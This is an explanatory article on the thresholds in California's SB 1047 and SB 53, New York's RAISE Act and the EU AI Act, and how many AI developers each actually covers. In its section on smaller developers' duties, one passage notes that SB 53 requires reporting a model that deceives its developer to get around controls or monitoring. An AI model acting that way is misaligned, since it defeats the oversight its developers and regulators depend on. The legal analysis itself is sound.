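# How many developers frontier AI thresholds actually cover

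## The charge that AI safety laws entrench large firms, and the reply from numbers

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Depending on the law, a developer may have to test a model for dangerous capabilities, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents to a public authority. The duties start at a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, the money spent on that computing, or yearly revenue. A covered developer is one that owes at least one duty under a law. Critics say that these laws entrench the largest AI companies by burdening their challengers. Supporters reply that hardly anyone except the largest companies has to comply.

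The dispute concerns five measures, two of them by the California state senator Scott Wiener. His Senate Bill (SB) 1047 would have required developers to test the largest models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener called the veto troubling because it left AI companies without binding restrictions (Fortune, 2024). SB 53, its narrower successor, mostly requires disclosure. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Anthropic's notice on complying with the law. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Illinois's counterpart is SB 315.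 The EU AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, has a systemic-risk tier that places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A provider is a firm that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

### The charge

Most of the well-known statements of the charge date from the summer of 2024, when SB 1047 was moving through the California legislature. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that the bill would do the most damage to the public sector, universities and "little tech" (the industry's name for startups), which were already behind the technology giants. She argued that holding the original developer liable for misuse of a model would make developers, especially new entrepreneurs, act defensively. She also argued that requiring developers to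 be able to shut a model down would scare people away from open models, which students and small firms depend on because they cannot build their own.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in an August 2 letter to Wiener that the bill would cost small firms proportionally more than large ones and so make the market more concentrated. Large software companies, it said, already employ the lawyers they need to handle certifications, audits and safety protocols, while startups have to hire outside counsel, and even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing. According to Pirate Wires (2024), the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent the letter. Andreessen Horowitz had a stake in the outcome because it had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, and it was criticizing the bill as it stood before the mid-August amendments.

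Those amendments did not satisfy Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, two Democratic members of Congress from California. In a letter to the speaker of the State Assembly, they warned of a significant danger that SB 1047 would cement the dominance of large AI companies by making it harder for small ones to compete (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Instead of exempting small firms, they wanted legislators to find ways for them to comply safely with the same requirements as large ones. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. In a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill*, she said California should enable small entrepreneurs and academia to dominate, "not Big Tech".

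A harsher version of the charge concerns motive. Fortune (July 2024) described it as a worry about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving a select few developers at the expense of competition or the public. Companies' positions on SB 1047 fit this version badly. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author backed the bill, recounts that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came around after the legislature took up its suggestions. But a law can entrench companies that lobbied against it, so the claim about effects needs a separate answer.

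### The reply

Supporters replied that the thresholds excluded small firms. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, his August 11 letter to Lofgren, Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies". He said it left out the vast majority of developers because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and derivative models that someone had overhauled at significant expense. The cost test was itself a response to the charge. The bill had defined its scope by computing alone until Wiener announced that it would add the $100 million test. Transformer's *Wiener* reported the announcement and quoted him as explaining, "We're not looking to cover startups".

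Others made the same case. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, answered Li in the same magazine with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He argued that the $100 million line would keep the bill from hampering innovation among startups. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Li had not made the limits on the bill's reach clear to her readers. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the cost test changed little in practice but was useful because it showed "very explicitly and clearly" that the bill applied only to a handful of big companies. Wiener, Bengio and Marcus all answered Li's worry about open models by pointing out that the shutdown duty ended once a model had left the developer's control.

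Supporters made the same reply for SB 53, which gained a revenue threshold as well. A July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly explains that a $100 million revenue threshold was added to the bill's definition of a large developer to avoid over-burdening smaller startups. A later Assembly analysis records that the legislature raised the threshold to $500 million to meet opponents' objections. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described the provisions as reaching only "a small number of well-resourced companies". When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it praised the exemptions for startups, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". A month later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment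 to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that SB 53 applied only to the very largest companies, exempting any with yearly revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was not persuaded. In a later piece, the firm grants that legislators are largely sympathetic to startups and mean to spare them, but argues that thresholds based on compute and training cost do not fit how developers now build AI, and so still risk covering the startups at the forefront.

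### What training compute measures

All of these thresholds depend, directly or through cost, on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it works through training data. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is easily confused with chip speed, which is the number of operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of a single Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs for a week at its rated speed.

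OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the A100's rated speed, that is roughly 105,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips running for ten and a half weeks. The real time would be longer because chips never work at full speed throughout a training run. These estimates are inexact. Andreessen Horowitz, citing estimates from public information, wrote in its letter that GPT-4 had probably passed 3 × 10^25. At 2 × 10^25, GPT-4 would be at about twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a fifth of California's threshold of 10^26.

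Legislators care about what a model can do, and they use compute as a proxy for it. The justification comes from scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute rises. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. The practical advantages matter just as much. As Heim and Koessler point out, a developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it begins, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. A third party such as a cloud provider can check the compute figure without seeing trade secrets. A developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model.

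Heim and Koessler list one more advantage of compute thresholds, and the reply from numbers depends on it. Because the cost of compute rises roughly in proportion to the amount used, a high enough threshold should cover rich developers and exempt poorer ones. They consider compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, useful as a first filter to help regulators decide where to look. They also expect cheaper computing and more efficient training methods to eventually bring less wealthy developers over any fixed threshold.

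### Four things a count can mean

"Only a handful" is a count, and people on both sides are often vague about what they are counting. It could be any of these:

- the models above a line;
- the developers that have trained a model above it;
- the developers that owe any duty at all;
- the developers that owe the heavier duties, in laws that have two levels.

The number of developers a law covers can differ from one duty to another, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a law requires every developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP to report serious incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety plan, which is the heavier duty. Universities are exempt. There are five organisations in this example.

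| Organisation | Models above the line | Yearly revenue | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 | $20 billion | lighter and heavier |
| Birch | 2 | $900 million | lighter and heavier |
| Cedar | 1 | $40 million | lighter only |
| Dale University | 1 | not relevant | none (exempt) |
| Elm | 0 | $3 billion | none |

Nine models are above the threshold. Four developers trained them, three developers owe some duty, and two owe the heavier duties. Someone could accurately cite nine to make the law sound sweeping or two to make it sound narrow. Cedar is an awkward case because it is small and may well be a challenger to Alder, yet it owes some duty, though not the heavier ones.

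The numbers need not shrink in that order either. If a law also put duties on firms that heavily modify someone else's model, a firm could have duties without having trained any model above the threshold, so the third number could exceed the second. Wiener's mention of overhauled derivative models suggests this could happen under SB 1047.

Real statements about SB 53 slip between these meanings. The law distinguishes a frontier developer, anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold, from a large frontier developer, which also has more than $500 million in revenue, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. The duty to publish a safety framework falls on the large ones, while the duty to report critical safety incidents falls on every frontier developer. Amodei's sentence about companies below $500 million is therefore true of the heavier duties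 only. Brookings writes that no current model meets the compute threshold and, a few lines later, that about five to eight companies fall under the law. A company can be a frontier developer before it has finished a model, so the two figures are not flatly contradictory, but the second looks like a list of rich AI companies more than a list of developers known to have started such a training run. (The zero is doubtful in any case, since by mid-2025 public information already pointed to models above the line.)

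### The reply as an argument

Supporters of these laws rarely write the reply out in full. Put together from the statements above, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Few developers meet the tests.
2. Those few are already large.
3. Everyone else owes little or nothing.
4. This will stay so, or legislators can keep it so.

Therefore the laws do not handicap challengers.

The claim that few developers meet the tests can be checked against estimates of training compute, company filings and regulators' records. How many do depends on the law and on which of the four counts one uses.

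Whether those few developers are already large depends partly on what "large" means. Duties that apply only above a revenue threshold cover large firms almost by definition. A compute or cost threshold is different because it measures what a developer spends, not what it earns. Andreessen Horowitz said that several startups in its own portfolio had each raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Such a startup could exceed a cost threshold with almost no revenue, and it is the kind of challenger that critics have in mind. Mowshowitz replies that a company with more than $100 million to spend on computing can hardly claim that it cannot afford ordinary compliance.

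The premise that everyone else owes little or nothing depends on exemptions and on how a law treats modified models. Andreessen Horowitz read the early August text of SB 1047 as covering anyone who modified a covered model in any way, whatever the cost, while Wiener read the bill as covering only expensive overhauls. Li's complaint about open models does not fit the premise neatly, because she expected harm to students and small developers who would have no duties themselves but would lose access to models built by others.

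In 2024, the two sides disagreed most about whom the thresholds would cover as time passed. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that fewer than ten models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2021 and more than forty had in 2023, and called it a "virtual certainty" that the bill's thresholds would soon cover many startups. Li expected universities to reach the thresholds if governments invested heavily in public research. Mowshowitz also thought the biggest training runs would soon cost far more than $100 million, but he concluded that a developer at that level in 2026 would be well behind the leaders, and that the bill already offered such developers a less demanding route.

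Legislators can raise or lower a threshold. Andreessen Horowitz objected both that SB 1047's thresholds would go out of date and that a new state agency would have the power to change them. SB 53 originally gave that power to California's attorney general, but the final version removed it and instead has the state's Department of Technology send the legislature yearly recommendations on whom the law should cover. Anthropic endorsed the bill but still wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Its stated concern was that some powerful models might escape the compute threshold, which is a reason to widen coverage.

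Lofgren and Eshoo would have rejected the conclusion even if they had granted every premise. They had heard the claim that only a few major firms would have to comply, and they saw a danger that those few firms could influence the regulatory process to protect their own power.

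## What the compute, cost and revenue tests say

Whether only a few developers meet the tests depends on how legislators drafted them. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 added a cost threshold, while SB 53 adds a revenue threshold only for its heavier duties. The RAISE Act began with SB 1047's approach and ended with SB 53's. The EU AI Act sets a compute threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and has no cost or revenue threshold. Its compute threshold is also less rigid, because a provider can argue a model out of the systemic-risk tier and the European Commission can add a smaller model to it.

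### SB 1047: compute and cost together

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, covered two kinds of model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The second was a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A firm that met both fine-tuning thresholds also counted as a developer.

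The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that the main threshold mirrored President Biden's executive order on AI, but only the compute figure did, since the order had no cost threshold.

The cost test required a developer to estimate the cost of training at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, regardless of what it actually paid. A company with its own chips would have priced the run as if it had rented them. Salaries, data and buildings did not count.

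The cost threshold would have exempted runs above the compute threshold only if computing cost less than one dollar per 10^18 operations, the price at which 10^26 operations cost $100 million. At higher prices, every run above the compute threshold also costs more than $100 million. Nvidia A100 chips running at their rated speed take about 89 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, so the break-even price is about $1.12 per chip-hour. At half the rated speed, it is 56 cents. Mowshowitz's view that the cost test changed little in practice therefore holds only while prices stay above the break-even point. For fine-tuned models, that point was much lower, at 33 cents per 10^18 operations.

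Both dollar figures would have risen with inflation from 2026. A state agency could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027 but not the $100 million threshold, as Inside Global Tech explains.

SB 1047 had no lighter tier. Before training a covered model, its developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

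### SB 53: compute for any duty, revenue for the heavier ones

SB 53 separates a developer's frontier status from its size, which SB 1047 had combined. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large one if its revenue also exceeds $500 million. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model built only to forecast the weather would not be covered, however much compute its training used.

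The lighter duties apply to every frontier developer. When it releases a frontier model, the developer has to publish a transparency report that gives its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It has to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Whistleblower protections also apply.

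A large frontier developer has to do all of this and also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Its transparency reports have to summarise its risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it has to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

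Summaries of the law sometimes miss this distinction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, says every frontier developer must publish summaries of risk assessments, but the statute requires this only of large ones. According to the Assembly's privacy committee, the final bill fines large frontier developers up to $1 million per violation. A small company that passes 10^26 therefore has legal duties but does not face that fine.

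### How the revenue line rose from $100 million to $500 million

The July 8, 2025 version of SB 53 had no revenue threshold. It covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A week later, Senator Wiener agreed to add a requirement of more than $100 million in yearly revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the July 16 hearing.

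Besides sparing startups, the committee had a second reason for adding a revenue test. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had convened a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li and two others, to advise on rules for frontier models. Their report concluded that compute thresholds work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve closer scrutiny, and the committee took this as grounds for a second test. This is a weak argument for a revenue test in particular, because the same report cautioned against the usual company-level thresholds.

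The $100 million figure came from Anthropic's proposal *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, published nine days before the hearing. Anthropic suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. The committee took only the revenue figure, so its test would not have covered a startup that spends billions before it earns much.

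The July amendments also deleted a proposed legislative finding that the 10^26 threshold "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars", and the enacted law does not include it. The finding was essentially the argument that the threshold covers few developers. Once the bill had a revenue threshold, the legislature no longer needed the finding to protect startups.

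By September 2, the revenue threshold had risen fivefold to $500 million. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, repeats the committee's wording about not over-burdening smaller startups and updates the figure, but doesn't explain the increase. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed it to opponents' objections in its September 11 analysis.

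It is less clear which opponents wanted the higher revenue threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the bill focused on the developer's size instead of the model's risk. They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model, and they quoted the expert group's warning about company-level thresholds. A higher revenue threshold makes the problem they described worse. Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", although the July text had no cost test. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, testified that the last round of amendments resulted from negotiations with stakeholders and the governor's administration. This evidence offers a political motive for raising the threshold, but no calculation that supports $500 million over $200 million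 or $1 billion.

The same round of changes also widened the bill. Under the July amendments, a company had to exceed both thresholds to be a large developer, and a company below the revenue threshold owed none of a large developer's duties. The September version gave such companies the lighter duties. Wiener told the committee that a smaller enterprise would "still have a more limited obligation", according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He did not want to place the same obligations on startups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI". Apart from a change in how the bill counted revenue, the amendments could therefore only shrink the group of companies with the heavier duties and enlarge the group with any duties at all.

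### New York's first test and its replacement

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, followed SB 1047. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also counted any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a larger one. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the main compute threshold.

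The duties applied to large developers, defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The spending condition was redundant for most developers, because anyone who had trained a frontier model from scratch had already spent more than $100 million on it. It mattered only for firms whose frontier models were all distilled. A firm that spent $6 million on each distilled model, for example, would have become a large developer only after training seventeen of them.

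Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text in December 2025 after negotiating substantial changes with the legislature. The amendments followed in March 2026 and adopted California's language, including its frontier developer category and its $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers. Because they came before the act took effect, the original cost test will never apply. Descriptions of RAISE from 2025, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison with SB 53, are accurate for the earlier bill but not for the current law.

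The switch to California's test lightens some developers' duties and increases others'. A startup with $40 million in revenue that spends $150 million on a run above 10^26 would have been a large developer with all the duties under the original test, but is a frontier developer with lighter duties under California's. The original test did not cover a company with $2 billion in revenue that spends only $80 million to pass 10^26, but the new one puts it in the heavier tier.

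### The EU's presumption, and the ways around it

The EU AI Act places a general-purpose model in its upper tier, for systemic risk, if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the act presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will.

With the notification, the provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier. The provider's size is not a ground for rebuttal, so a startup with no income and one model above 10^25 FLOP is in the same position as Google.

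The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A summary by California's expert group, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the estimated cost and energy use of training, results on capability tests, and reach, for instance 10,000 registered business users. A provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

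A list of models above 10^25 FLOP is therefore only a first approximation of the EU tier, because successful rebuttals can remove models from the tier and designations can add others. Providers of models in the tier must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

The act also places lighter duties, mostly documentation and a copyright policy, on providers of general-purpose models generally. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat training compute of 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. So in the EU, the claim that only a handful of firms have duties could be true only of the systemic-risk tier.

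### Counting rules that decide close cases

Whether a developer near a threshold is covered can depend on which computing counts, when the count begins and whose revenue goes into the total. These choices don't change the result for developers well above or below the threshold.

Developers now train models in stages. A long first run on general data is followed by fine-tuning and often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the first run and 3 × 10^25 in later stages would pass SB 53's threshold of 10^26, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, because the law counts the original run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". SB 1047's definition of a covered model had no such rule, and its separate test for fine-tuning applied only to models that were already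 covered. The same developer could therefore have argued that it had never passed 10^26 in a single training run. The EU's count is the broadest, because the recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of its act, also include computing used to generate artificial training data.

SB 53 leaves unclear whether a firm that modifies another company's model must count the compute used to train the original. The law adds the original run to the changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a firm takes another company's model, trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own, the total passes the 10^26 threshold. But under the definition of a frontier developer, the firm itself must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. That makes it more natural to count only the firm's own compute, though a court could be asked to decide.

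Under SB 53, a company can become a frontier developer by starting a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, which may be months before it has a model to release. Little changes in practice at that point, since the transparency report is due only at release. However, a company with enough revenue must have a framework for its frontier models whether or not it has released any. SB 1047 also applied before a model existed, and it required more at that stage because safeguards had to be in place before training began. New York's original text, by contrast, referred to developers that had trained a frontier model.

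The committee's July analysis incorrectly described large developers as those "with access to" 10^26 floating-point operations per second. The legal threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed, and it applies to computing power a developer has used or intends to use. A cloud company with vast data centres is therefore not a frontier developer if it has no model of its own that meets the threshold.

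The revenue test counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are those who control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with no sales is therefore a large frontier developer if it belongs to a large corporation and passes the compute threshold. An independent laboratory with the same model may not be, even if it has a rich minority investor, because an investor without control is not an affiliate. The July amendment had counted only the developer's own revenue, which would have let a corporation stay below the revenue threshold by keeping its AI work in a subsidiary with few sales.

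The revenue need not come from AI. A bank or carmaker with revenue above $500 million would enter the heavier tier as soon as it trained a model above 10^26, which is one of the results the expert group had warned about. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company keeps its lighter duties until the following January. A company whose revenue falls back below $500 million can leave the heavier tier, but it remains a frontier developer because that definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model, with no time limit.

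### Why a joint test covers fewer developers

SB 1047 combined a compute test with a cost test, and SB 53's heavier tier combines compute with revenue. A developer has to pass both tests to be covered, so a joint test can never cover more developers than the stricter of the two would alone, and it usually covers fewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 developers have passed 10^26, 6,000 companies have more than $500 million in revenue, and 10 companies are on both lists. The joint test would cover 10 companies, compared with 15 under the compute test alone.

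The more closely a second test tracks the first, the less it excludes. The cost of compute rises almost in step with the amount used, so SB 1047's cost test would have excluded only training runs that were unusually cheap for their size. Revenue is much less closely tied to compute. Most companies with high revenue have never trained a large model, and a well-funded startup can train one before it has much to sell. SB 53's revenue test exempts that startup from the heavier duties, whereas a cost test would not have exempted it if it had paid market rates for compute. Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about its own well-funded startups therefore applies fully to SB 1047, but only to the lighter duties of SB 53.

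Joining tests with "or" covers more developers. Anthropic has since proposed covering models above 10^25 if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The spending test would again cover the startup that spends heavily before it earns, if it spends more than $1 billion. Because only AI revenue counts, the bank or carmaker would be exempt unless it had a very large AI business or AI research budget.

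The California, New York and EU tests compare as follows.

| Law | Status | Compute line | Cost line | Revenue line | Duties that attach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Over 10^26; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Over $100 million; over $10 million for fine-tuning | None | One tier: safeguards before training, safety protocol, risk assessment, yearly audit |
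| SB 53 (California) | In effect since January 1, 2026 | Over 10^26 | None | Over $500 million with affiliates, for the heavier duties only | Lighter: short transparency report, incident reports. Heavier: published risk framework, summaries of risk assessments |
| RAISE Act as first signed (New York) | Replaced in March 2026 before taking effect | Over 10^26; none for distilled models | Over $100 million per model, or $5 million if distilled; over $100 million in aggregate | None | One tier: safety protocol, incident reports within 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk |
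| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Over 10^26 | None | Over $500 million for large frontier developers | Two tiers on California's model |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | In effect; tier's duties apply since August 2025 | Presumption above 10^25; rebuttal above it and designation below it possible | None | None | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |

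## Exemptions for startups, academics and firms that adapt existing models

A developer can be free of these duties because it falls below a threshold or because a law explicitly exempts its type of developer. A startup that has stayed below 10^26 operations has none of these duties under SB 53 until it starts a larger training run, whereas a developer exempted by type keeps its exemption even if it passes 10^26.

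Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended RAISE Act exempts startups as such, so a startup is protected only if it stays below their thresholds. The EU's systemic-risk tier has no exemption for small firms either. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, extends the AI Act's existing concessions for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones. But entry to the systemic-risk tier still depends on a model's compute and capabilities.

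In the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the California legislature found that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This finding does not extend to small companies at the frontier. In a later finding, the legislature warned that models from smaller companies behind the frontier may become dangerous too, and that the state may then need more legislation.

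### Universities and research

Only New York exempts universities by name. The RAISE Act as first signed excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of a large developer to the extent that they were doing academic research. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, moves the exemption to a separate section and limits it to institutions in New York State. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to New York's research institutions.

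The exemption depends on the activity as well as the institution. Columbia University would be exempt when training a model for academic research, but probably not when training one to sell. Stanford, in California, would have no exemption if it offered a model above the threshold in New York. The University of California might fall outside the act altogether, because the amended act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, which seems to leave out public institutions.

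SB 53 has no university exemption and doesn't define "person". A private university that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would probably be a frontier developer. It could also be in the tier with heavier obligations, alongside Google, because the largest research universities take in billions of dollars a year. The law doesn't specify whether tuition, research grants and hospital income count as gross revenue.

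The EU's AI Act exempts research regardless of who does it. According to the text kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, or to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market.

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes research and prototyping before release as outside the act, but this exclusion has limits. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run starts, so the duty to notify the Commission can arise before there is a model to release. A model kept in-house can also still count as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides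 to others.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If the licence is permissive enough, such a model can qualify for the EU's open-source exemption. Its provider then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model, and a provider outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

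Many models loosely called open would fail the conditions. The European Commission requires the provider to let anyone use, change and redistribute the model under its licence, and to publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that makes firms with very many users obtain separate permission. The provider may sell optional support, but it loses the exemption if the model is available only on its own paid or advertising-funded platform.

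A systemic-risk model loses the open-source exemption, so its provider must meet the ordinary documentation duties as well as the extra ones. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no open-source exemption at any level. They also leave out SB 1047's shutdown duty, which Fei-Fei Li thought would scare developers away from open models.

### What a smaller frontier developer owes

A frontier developer below SB 53's revenue threshold does not need a safety framework, and its transparency report could fit on one page. The developer can include the required facts in a model card, the technical summary that developers often publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets if it explains the redaction and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

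Incident reports should be rare, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly and excludes ordinary errors such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice. One kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a weapon or a cyberattack. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury.

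The remaining kind of incident is harder for a small company to handle. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, whether or not anyone is hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Recognising such a case takes some safety expertise, even though the law doesn't require smaller developers to run safety tests.

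The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It must tell them about these rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Only large frontier developers must set up an anonymous reporting channel.

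In GovBuddy's text of SB 53, fines apply only to large developers, so the only enforcement tool it clearly provides against smaller ones is employee lawsuits, in which a court can award attorney's fees. If a startup failed to publish its transparency report, California's attorney general could perhaps use the state's general law against unlawful business practices, but a court might not agree.

Under New York's lighter tier, a frontier developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and New York's act, unlike California's, has no whistleblower section. Only large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and help pay for the office that supervises them. That office may also consider further reporting requirements, under a clause that does not mention developer size. New York could therefore add to a startup's duties by regulation,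 while California would need a new law.

The EU's maximum fine can take a larger share of turnover from small firms than from large ones. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €50 million it equals 30% of turnover. As a concession to newcomers, the Commission promised to give "particular consideration", in the period after the duties began in August 2025, to companies that had not yet put a systemic-risk model on the market.

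### Firms that build on another company's model

Most firms that use AI never train a large model. They build products on models they pay to access or on open models they download. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies which only use, license, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers under the amended RAISE Act. The same should be true in California, because its definition of a frontier developer is almost word for word the same.

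Whether firms that fine-tune models are exempt is less clear, because fine-tuning is a form of training. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had special tests for models derived from other models. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no such tests, and they leave unclear whether a firm that fine-tunes another company's model must count the compute used to train the original model.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative test because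 the same amount of additional training data requires more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would be harder on firms that modify large models.

A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that firms making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). The one-third rule achieves this for now, since the Commission believes few modifications meet it. The Commission expects the number could rise as modifiers use more compute.

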